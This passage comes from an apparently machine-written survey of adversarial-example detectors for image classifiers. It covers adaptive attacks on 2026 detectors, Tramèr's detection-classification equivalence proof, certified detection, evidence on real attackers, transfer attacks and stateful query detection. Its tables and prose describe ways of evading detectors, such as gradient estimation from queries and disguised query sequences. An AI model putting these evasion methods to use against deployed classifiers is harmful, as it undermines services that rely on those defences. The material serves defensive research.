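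With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the combined test detected every batch of ten pictures altered by an ordinary attack. When the attacker also tried to reduce the test's measure, the test detected 82 per cent of batches of ten and 99.8 per cent of batches of twenty. For batches of ten, the detection rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent with the spread measure alone, and from 49 to 39 per cent with the noise measure alone. The combined test may resist this attack better because it is difficult to lower both measures at once, or because the combined formula is harder for a gradient search to minimise.

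An attacker can also hide adversarial pictures among natural ones. In batches of fifty where 80 per cent were natural, the combined test detected an ordinary attack only 35 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the incoming pictures can trigger an alarm. The test is therefore better suited to alerting an operator to a possible attack than to rejecting individual pictures.

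### How the 2026 tests compare with the 2017 rules

The table checks the five detectors from 2026 against Carlini and Wagner's five rules.

| Detector | Strong attacks | White-box attack on both | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Harder data than MNIST | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes; 57% bypass | Yes; 21.5% | Yes | Yes |
| GraphRectify | Up to 100 steps | Yes, with a warning sign | No, mainly AUC | Yes | None mentioned |
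| GeoDetect | Ten steps in the main tests | Yes, with mixed results | No, AUC | Yes, including ImageNet | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, but only transfer attacks | No | No, precision and recall | Yes | Trained weights promised |
| USAD | Yes | Yes, for batches | No, 5% only | Yes, including ImageNet | Yes |

The bypass and detection rates in the table are for CIFAR-10. Four of the five teams attacked their own detector, and all of them tested on more than MNIST. Reporting has improved less, since only the verifier paper gives the true positive rate at 1 per cent false positives. Following the rules makes a result easier to interpret, but it doesn't make a detector strong. The verifier's test is the most complete, and it shows that most successful attacks get past the verifier.

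A designer's own attack can establish a minimum evasion rate for a detector. If 57 per cent of successful attacks bypass the verifier, a better search can only raise that figure, so the detector is at most as robust as measured. Its true robustness can be much lower, as it was for the detector that Zimmermann and colleagues broke.

The same tests can show progress against the attacks the designers tried. The fall from 99.8 to 53.8 per cent is good evidence of such progress, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far changed only the adaptive training. It doesn't rule out gradient masking, since they trained and tested the verifier with similar gradient searches. An attack that uses no gradients, or one that transfers examples from a separately trained verifier, would help check for masking, and anyone can try both on the published code.

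## Proofs that link detection to robust classification

Attack experiments test one detector at a time, but Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. The classifier withstands perturbations half as large as those the detector handles, and it may take impossibly long to run. Even so, anyone who claims to have a remarkable detector is also claiming to have a remarkable classifier, and researchers know far more about how well classifiers perform.

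### Risk with and without rejection

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single system f, which either labels an input or rejects it. The risk of f is the share of natural inputs that it mislabels or rejects.

Robust risk extends this to altered inputs. For a classifier that can't reject anything, it is

average over (x, y) of max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1[ f(x̂) ≠ y ]

Here x is a natural input with correct label y, x̂ is an altered version of it, d is the distance and ε is the budget. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong label anywhere within the budget counts against x. For a system that can reject, the bracket becomes

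1[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor "reject" ]

Rejecting an altered input is now acceptable, but f must still label the unaltered input correctly. Otherwise, a designer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Subtracting these risks from one gives robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection. If, of ten natural pictures, f mislabels one, rejects another, and gives a wrong label to at least one altered version of three more, its robust accuracy with detection is 50 per cent.

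### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose that f is robust in this sense for a natural input x and a budget of ε. Tramèr's classifier g takes an input z, which may be an altered version of x, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f gives a label, g gives the same one.
2. If f rejects z, search for any input z′ within ε/2 of z that f accepts, and give f's label for z′.
3. If no such input exists, pick a label at random.

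This classifier is right about every z within ε/2 of x. If f accepts z, its label is correct, because z is well inside the budget of ε. If f rejects z, the search can't come back empty, since x itself lies within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted input z′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far z′ can be from x:

d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

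So z′ is also within the budget, and f correctly labels every input it accepts there. Therefore g can fail on x at ε/2 only if f fails on x at ε, so the robust risk of g at ε/2 is no higher than that of f at ε.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with natural inputs of class A at 0 and those of class B at 10. The detector accepts inputs within 1 of either point and rejects the rest. An attacker with a budget of 8.8 can move an input from 0 only as far as 8.8, and the detector doesn't accept inputs as B until 9, so it is robust at 8.8. An attacker with half that budget moves an input from 0 to 4.4. The detector rejects it, so g searches between 0 and 8.8. The only accepted inputs in that range are between 0 and 1 and have the label A, so g correctly answers A.

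The guarantee no longer holds with a budget of 9.2. An attacker can move an input from 0 to 9.1, where the detector accepts it as B. Given an input at 4.6, g searches between 0 and 9.2 and may find 9.1 before 0.

The budget halves because correcting an input requires knowing where it came from. An input at 5 could have started at 0 or at 10, so no classifier can be right in both cases, but a detector can reject the input.

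The search can also test a detector. If it starts from an altered picture within ε/2 of the original and finds an accepted picture with the wrong label within ε/2 of that altered picture, the accepted picture is at most ε from the original, so it is an adversarial example that gets past the detector.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares his construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can correct errors. If the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111, the receiver can detect up to four flipped digits, because it takes five to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct at most two, by choosing the nearest valid message, because after three flips the nearest one is no longer the message that was sent.

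Natural inputs correspond to valid messages, and g's search corresponds to looking for a nearby valid message. But an engineer designing a code can choose valid messages that are far apart and give the receiver a complete list of them. The designer of a detector can't choose how far apart pictures of cats and dogs are, and the detector has to learn from examples which pictures count as natural.

### Building a detector from a classifier

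Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels an input z with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects z.

Suppose this detector accepts an altered input x̂, at most ε from x, with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels it too. The classifier is therefore not robust at ε/2 for x.

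In the example with numbers, a classifier that labels inputs below 5 as A and all others as B is robust to changes of up to 4.4. The detector built from it accepts inputs below 0.6 as A and inputs from 9.4 upwards as B, and rejects everything in between. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 8.8, the detector therefore rejects it.

Tramèr states this converse for any distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint between two inputs, which some measures don't provide. If every two different inputs were at distance 1, any accurate classifier would be robust at a distance of ½, because no other input would be that close. The detector would then never reject anything, although an attacker allowed to change an input by a distance of 1 could turn it into any other. The proof works for L2 and L-infinity distance, where the average of two pictures is a midpoint.

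The classifier g is at least as accurate on natural inputs as the detector it came from. The detector in the converse, however, rejects every natural input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2, so its accuracy on natural inputs is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench, a public catalogue of defences tested with AutoAttack, labels 93.6 per cent of natural pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent at 8/255. If those figures are accurate, the detector built from this classifier would have a robust accuracy with detection of about 75 per cent at 16/255. It would also reject at least 18 per cent of natural pictures, the ones that the classifier gets right only when nobody alters them.

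### What the search costs

Neither construction is practical. If ε/2 is 4 grey levels, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 9^3,072 neighbours to check. A gradient search can look for a neighbour that the detector accepts, but it may miss one that exists, in which case g's label is a guess. Tramèr left open whether an efficient construction exists, but thought this approach unlikely to yield one.

The theorem rules out a large gap between robust detection and robust classification, if one ignores computing time, but it does not rule out good detectors. Researchers generally presume that robust classification is possible, because small changes to a picture rarely mislead people, and by the converse of the theorem, a robust classifier would yield an equally robust detector.

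That proviso matters in security, where an adversarial example is dangerous only if an attacker can find it. Robust risk counts every adversarial example that exists, including those no attacker could find in a reasonable time. A detector might protect a service by making the remaining adversarial examples very hard to find. The classifier g would not have this protection, because its unlimited search could find inputs that attackers can't.

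Theorists have built tasks in which computing power determines whether the attacker or the defender wins. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) describe one based on encryption in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. Each natural input contains a public key, a readable bit, and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, but a classifier can easily learn to answer with the readable one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another random bit beside it, so the readable bit is wrong half the time. A defender who can't break the encryption can't tell a mismatched input from a natural one. With unlimited computing power, the defender could decrypt the bit and catch every mismatch.

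Detection is impossible for any efficient defender in this task, a stronger conclusion than Tramèr's. But the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs conceal information in a similar way. The attacker may also submit any input, not only a slightly altered one.

The proofs also work only for measures of distance that satisfy the triangle inequality. A common model of real-world attacks lets the attacker change anything inside one small patch of the picture, such as a sticker on a road sign. Two such changes in opposite corners combine into one that no single small patch can cover, so patch size violates the triangle inequality and Tramèr's result doesn't extend to patch attacks.

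### Is data or computation the bottleneck?

The theorem shows that a good detector can be turned into an excellent but slow classifier. This would mean little in practice if unlimited computing time made robust classification easy, but Tramèr argues that data is the scarcer resource. His constructions use the trained detector or classifier as it is and need no new training examples, so in terms of data, detection and classification are equally hard apart from the factor of two in the perturbation budget.

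He offers several pieces of evidence. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task of telling two Gaussian distributions apart, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training pictures, so the method evidently has enough computing power to fit the examples it sees, but it fails to generalise to new pictures. Moreover, g uses its unlimited computation only to label inputs after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

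Later work mostly supports this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports how CIFAR-10 robustness grows with model size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. The best earlier methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required. The fitted curves rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent, so scaling alone would not bring a breakthrough. However, synthetic images blur Tramèr's distinction, because a defender with enough computing power can generate more training data.

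The most direct evidence comes from defences that, like g, do extra computation on each input before labelling it. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Croce and colleagues tested several of these defences with adaptive attacks. None improved on a fixed robust classifier, and all of them needed more computation to label an input.

Gluch and colleagues prove that such extra work can help in principle. They construct a task on which a defence that computes after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model trained on a comparable budget. But the task is generative, meaning that one question has many valid answers, and the equivalence between detecting and correcting doesn't hold for such tasks in general. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than answering them well.

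The case for data as the bottleneck is therefore good but circumstantial for small perturbations of ordinary pictures. Tramèr says he doesn't know the answer.

### Limits that carry over to detectors

Some theorems limit classifiers regardless of their running time, and these also limit detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, every classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs has a high robust risk. If a detector for the same task combined high accuracy with low robust risk at twice the perturbation budget, Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier that did so at the original budget, which is impossible.

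Tramèr's paper reverses the factor here. It extends the limit to detectors at half the classifier's budget, but his theorem supports only the weaker statement, which covers detectors at double the budget. In the numerical example, no classifier is robust at 5, but a detector is robust at 8.8 and therefore also at 2.5, which the half-budget version would rule out.

The same reasoning applies to Schmidt's result about data, and to a proof by Tramèr and Dan Boneh that increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness to another. It doesn't apply to theorems in which a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute, because the slow classifier g would not contradict them.

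In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) studied two-class problems in which a classifier can reject an input instead of labeling it. They proved that such a classifier can become more robust only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, whichever inputs it rejects. For example, a classifier that rejects everything near the boundary between the classes also rejects the natural inputs there.

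### Checking whether a claim is plausible

Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to judge new detectors before anyone has attacked them. Suppose one team claims 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and another claims the same accuracy with detection at 8/255. The theorem implies that the second team's detector could be turned into a classifier as robust as the first team's, though a slow one. In 2022, when the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent, the first claim would have drawn immediate suspicion, but the second might have passed as a good detector.

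Most designers report error rates rather than robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr uses a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − classification errors − false positives − missed attacks

The bound is pessimistic because adding the error rates may count the same image more than once. A CIFAR-10 detector published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021 had 5 per cent classification errors, 20 per cent false positives and at most 19 per cent missed attacks, for an L2 budget of 4.0. Subtracting these rates from 100 per cent implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent at an L2 distance of 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10 per cent at that distance.

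He applied the check to 14 published detectors, including several already described and those by Raghuram and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, Ma and Liu, Lee and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. The table gives ten of the comparisons.

| Detector | Pictures | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
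| Raghuram | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

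The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, usually by a wide margin. Miller's detector would have yielded a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, compared with 30 per cent for the best known classifier. None of the detectors' designers had announced a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr likens this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a mathematical proof is wrong, which is that the method seems to give a much stronger result that the authors never mention.

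Raghuram's result on MNIST is suspicious even without the theorem. An L2 distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can usually replace the digit with a real one from another class, which no detector could distinguish from a clean input.

These comparisons depend on how one interprets the designers' results. Many designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treated their numbers as estimates of the worst case. Some designers might reply that they never claimed to measure the worst case. If so, their results provide little evidence of how the detectors perform against an informed attacker, which was the purpose of testing them.

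The check can also miss a false claim if the claim is modest. Roth's detector passed with a claim of 66 per cent, below the 79 per cent for classifiers, although Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded it completely in 2020. Attackers had also broken several of the other detectors before 2022, so the list shows that the check agrees with known failures but not that it predicts new ones.

### The check in 2026

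Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some claims that looked absurd then might look reasonable now. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 rather than 4/255, but a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to 8/255 also withstands those up to 4/255. From the figures that Bunzel reports, the best classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255 must therefore be between 75.28 and 93.6 per cent.

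Robust classifiers still fall short of what three of the old claims imply. Ma and Liu's 96 per cent at 4/255 implies a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy at 2/255, but none of the 98 robust classifiers that Bunzel compares is that accurate even on natural pictures, where the highest figure is 95.2 per cent. The claims by Lee's and Li's teams imply classifiers with at least 80 per cent accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255, but the best in the catalogue has only 75.28 per cent at the smaller budget of 8/255.

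*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that classifiers' accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent, which suggests a rough ceiling for future claims. In a small experiment, people labelled pictures from an attack on the study's best classifier, and the researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent. Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their original labels. If 90 per cent is the limit for classifiers at 8/255, a detector that claims more than 90 per cent at 16/255 needs an explanation.

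The November 2026 verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far gives no reason for such suspicion. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, subtracting the rates of classifier errors (7.0 per cent), false positives (5.6) and missed attacks (57.2) from 100 gives a lower bound on robust accuracy of about 30 per cent. This implies a classifier with about 30 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79 per cent of 2022. For the larger L2 attack, which nearly always evaded the verifier, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative.

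The best classifier in RobustBench, which never rejects an input, reaches 75 per cent at the same budget, while the verifier system reaches at most about 42 per cent. The RobustBench classifier is about as accurate on natural images as the classifier that the verifier protects (93.6 against 93.0 per cent), though it is a far larger network.

### Certified detection

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given picture within the budget can succeed. Unlike an attack result, it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has searched for an attack. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a network with an extra "reject" class and certified it with interval bounds.

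Interval bounds track the range that each value in the network can take. If an attacker can move pixel value a between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel value b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each final score. Suppose the ranges for a picture of a cat are 1 to 5 for "cat", −1 to 3 for "dog" and 3.5 to 6 for "reject". The ranges for "cat" and "dog" overlap, so an ordinary classifier would get no certificate for this picture. But "reject" always scores above "dog", so no perturbation within the budget can make the network answer "dog".

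These ranges are often wider than necessary because the method doesn't track how values depend on one another. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but the interval method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The extra width builds up from layer to layer, so a network may be safe on many pictures for which the method can't prove it.

Tramèr compared this detector with IBP-CROWN, a certified classifier from 2020, at half the budget. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a certified accuracy of 37 per cent at 8/255, and the classifier had 39 per cent at 4/255. With the detector at 16/255 and the classifier at 8/255, the figures were 32 and 33 per cent. This agreement is striking because the theorem requires it only for the best possible systems. Tramèr cautions that it means less for certified systems than for others, because unlimited computation could plausibly produce much better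 certificates by checking every picture within the budget.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, improved the method by giving the network several "reject" classes, because a single one may not cover all the ways in which pictures can be adversarial. The extra classes tended to become copies of one another, so the researchers added a penalty for classes that the network hardly used.

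| CIFAR-10 | Larger budget 8/255 | Larger budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP-CROWN, no rejection, at half the budget | 39% | 33% |
| One "reject" class | 37% | 32% |
| Several, interval bounds | 38.6% | 35.4% |
| Several, tighter bounds | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Several, accuracy on natural pictures | 43.3% | 33.8% |

The newer figures use a looser measure, which makes them seem better than the classifier's. Baharlouei and colleagues count a picture as certified if the network labels it correctly *or* rejects it, even if the picture is unaltered. This is how their certified accuracy at 16/255, 37.2 per cent, can exceed the accuracy on natural pictures, which is impossible under Tramèr's stricter definition. Under that definition, the detector can reach at most 33.8 per cent at 16/255, close to the classifier's 33 per cent at 8/255.

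The 42.5 per cent in the table is also doubtful. It corresponds to a certified error of 57.55 per cent, but in another of their experiments at 8/255, a gradient attack succeeded on 60.29 per cent of pictures. Accuracy on natural pictures was almost the same in both experiments. If they used the same network and the same measure, one of the numbers must be wrong, because an attack's success rate cannot exceed the certified error.

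The networks with these certificates mislabel or reject more than half of natural pictures, while ordinary classifiers get over 90 per cent of them right.

### Certificates for existing classifiers

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) proposes a way to add certified detection to a classifier without retraining it. The classifier abstains when the values an input produces inside it are unusually far from those produced by the training images. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that either the classifier abstains on an adversarial example or the perturbation is larger than a computable minimum. This guarantee covers only adversarial examples made from training images, and it assumes a known limit on how fast the internal values can change as the input changes.

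Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, rely on a similar limit, the Lipschitz constant L. If the input changes by an L2 distance of r, the classifier's scores change by at most Lr. Let q(x) be the margin, the lead of the top class over the next one. For an adversarial example x̂ within a budget of ε, they prove that

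q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The attacker must erase the original class's lead before the wrong class can gain one, so a small perturbation budget allows the wrong class only a small lead. The defender doesn't know q(x), but q(x) can't be negative, so a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε misses no successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, it rejects every input whose margin is 0.71 or less, including natural ones.

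This works for networks designed to have a small, known L, which usually makes them less accurate. For ordinary networks, the values of L that can be proved are so large that the detector would reject everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L around each input. The defender runs a gradient attack on the incoming picture z, within the same budget ε, and compares the margins before and after the attack.

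Most terms cancel in their formulas for the simpler of their two detectors, so it rejects z exactly when the defender's own attack changes z's label. This is close to Tramèr's converse, with a search radius of ε instead of ε/2. With the larger radius, a complete search would detect every successful adversarial example, because the original picture lies within ε of it and has a different label. But the search also finds differently labelled neighbours for many natural pictures, and a gradient search isn't complete.

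On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, and 62 to 82 per cent of these rejections were certified. This is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because a certificate requires the estimate of L to be large enough for the pair of original and altered pictures, and a defender never sees the original. The researchers could check this condition only because they had made the attacks themselves. An attacker can also look for examples outside the certified share.

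False positives are a more immediate problem. With an L2 budget of 0.5, about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly, the more elaborate detector rejected 93.6 per cent of natural CIFAR-10 pictures. This is expected, since Carlini and Wagner needed an average distance of only 0.169 to change an ordinary classifier's label. On ImageNet, every tested attack was caught with a false positive rate of only 3.6 per cent, but the budget was 0.1, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per value if spread evenly over a picture of the usual size.

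Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, which cut the detector's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.6 to 32.2 per cent while still catching at least 99 per cent of attacks. The detector improved because the new classifier was harder to fool.

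## Evidence on attackers who know less, in the laboratory and in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and makes only small changes to the input. Few attackers outside the laboratory seem to fit this description, since they rarely have the parameters of the system they want to fool and rarely need the change to be invisible. Tests with small white-box perturbations may therefore measure a rare threat and give defenders little information about the attacks they actually face.

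### Does an attacker need a small change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers must make changes that nobody can notice. They found no compelling example, though they easily found attackers with looser constraints.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An indistinguishable change to a given input | None found |
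| Any change that preserves the content | Pirated video of a boxing match, cropped or filmed from a screen |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Papers on small perturbations often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

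An attacker may be able to fool a classifier without altering a picture. In the test set attack, the attacker submits natural pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and Wagner used mislabelled 8.5 per cent of natural pictures, so an attacker choosing at random would need about twelve tries on average. These pictures contain no perturbations for a detector to find. Many defences also lower accuracy on natural pictures, which makes this attack easier.

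Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small perturbations. When the attacker could change the background freely while leaving the digit legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could fool it by adding a line at a random angle, which took a median of six queries.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of its argument. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also argued that how much accuracy on ordinary inputs a defender should give up depends on how often attackers appear. In one example, a hardened classifier made up for its extra errors on natural pictures only if attackers of the tested kind were present at least 7.1 per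 cent of the time.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that if the attacker commits to a method first, the resulting examples follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can train a detector on them. They note that Carlini and Wagner did not discuss whether the ten detectors might be useful in this way. The tests with unaware attackers provide partial evidence on this question. After training on the L2 attack, Grosse's and Gong's detectors worked well against new examples on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10.

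### How attackers evade deployed classifiers

Evidence from deployed systems comes mainly from phishing and spam, not photographs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to examine by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

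They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of human effort. Yet of 88 papers on attacking machine learning from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's time.

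Deployed classifiers are often part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. An attacker has to get past all the layers, and the system responds with a delay, so it is harder to learn which change helped. Apruzzese and colleagues report that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

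*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't obtain the gradients of such a system, and its operators don't intend them to query it. The most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly.

This is good evidence of what attackers do while simple tricks still work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses small perturbations. The company's sample contained pages that had left the detector uncertain, but a gradient attack can make a classifier confidently wrong, and such a page would not have reached the experts. The Incident Database has a similar gap, because a perturbation that nobody notices looks like an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

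They also argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their goal with the least effort. If so, a defender who blocks the easy methods may push attackers towards more elaborate ones. Data on attackers who succeeded with easy methods provide little evidence of what a determined attacker would do after those methods failed.

Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. This attacker follows almost the same procedure as one who uses gradients, but chooses which changes to try less efficiently.

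### Attacks made on a copy

Defenders can't count on keeping parameters secret. Insiders may leak them, companies may publish them, and an attacker with enough queries can train a copy that behaves much like the original. An attacker may not need the real parameters, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much this kind of secrecy helps. In their standard test, they trained the attacker's substitute on one half of the training data and the defender's model on the other. The figures below are for MNIST.

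| Detector | Success on the defender's model | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 5.1 |
| Extra class (Grosse) | 98% | 5.3 |
| Density (Feinman) | Succeeded, no rate given | 3.81, as with full knowledge |
| Dropout (Feinman) | 90% | 3.68 |
| Dropout, stronger attack | 98% | 4.23 |

Secrecy made the attack more conspicuous. Even with no detector to evade, an attacker without full knowledge needed a distortion of 5.1, two and a half times the 2.05 that was enough with full knowledge. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 5.1 changes each pixel by about 46 brightness levels, well above the point at which Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice. Grosse's detector increased the required distortion by only 4 per cent, and Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong's.

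For the density detector, the defender used 95 per cent of the training data and the attacker used only the remaining 5 per cent. The attack still worked, with no extra distortion. The density score is an average over training pictures, which a small sample can estimate well, so hiding the rest of the data gives the defender very little protection.

The dropout attack transferred well because it had to work on networks with units randomly removed, which the attacker had not seen. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time at a distortion of 4.23, less than the 5.1 needed to fool a classifier with no detector. Targeting many networks at once probably makes examples transfer better. If so, 5.1 overstates the distortion that a skilled attacker without the parameters would need.

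In the test of Metzen's detector, the attacker knew the classifier and lacked only the detector's parameters. Low-confidence examples transferred 84 per cent of the time. High-confidence examples transferred 98 per cent of the time but had 28 per cent more distortion. The paper says this test used MNIST, though elsewhere it describes the detector as one for CIFAR-10 only.

These simulated attackers knew how the defender had trained the model and usually had as much data as the defender, from the same source. A real attacker may have to guess the design and collect different pictures, which could lower the success rate. The results therefore show that hiding the parameters does not by itself make these detectors safe. A failed transfer would have been much weaker evidence, because an attacker can train another copy and try again.

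### Published image encoders

Several of the 2026 detectors protect systems that use CLIP or a similar image encoder, the network that computes a picture's embedding. Anyone can download CLIP's parameters. An attacker who knows that a service uses such an encoder has white-box access to a large part of the system and lacks only what the operator has added, such as the detector's parameters and threshold.

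The attack on Metzen's detector assumed much the same situation, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues made a similar assumption in an informed attack on their own detector. That attack left one version of the detector no better than guessing on two models.

Public parameters don't expose every service, because an operator can retrain an encoder on private data or avoid revealing which encoder the service uses. How common white-box access was in 2026 therefore depends on how many services used a public encoder unchanged, and laboratory experiments can't establish that number.

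### Looking for a run of similar queries

An attacker with neither the parameters nor a good copy can still send pictures to the service and learn from its answers. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from n slightly different pictures:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

Here each uᵢ is a random direction and σ is a small step. Suppose that a picture has two pixels, σ is 0.1 and the attacker tries the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the loss changes by 0.4, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.2, multiplying each direction by its change and adding the results gives (1.2, 0.4). Dividing by σn = 0.4 gives a gradient of (3, 1). The starting value of the loss doesn't affect the result because the four directions add up to zero. If the service returns only labels, the attacker needs many more queries, because each answer contains less information.

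All these pictures are nearly the same, which is unusual for a harmless user. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that looks for this similarity. The detector is *stateful*, meaning that it keeps a record of earlier queries, and it tries to catch people while they are making an adversarial example instead of judging each picture on its own.

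The detector uses a small network to turn each query into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained this network to give similar numbers to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary training pictures, sent in random order, would raise an alarm.

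| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success | Mean queries | Mean alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gradient | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary between classes | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimating the gradient with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Training a local copy on the answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

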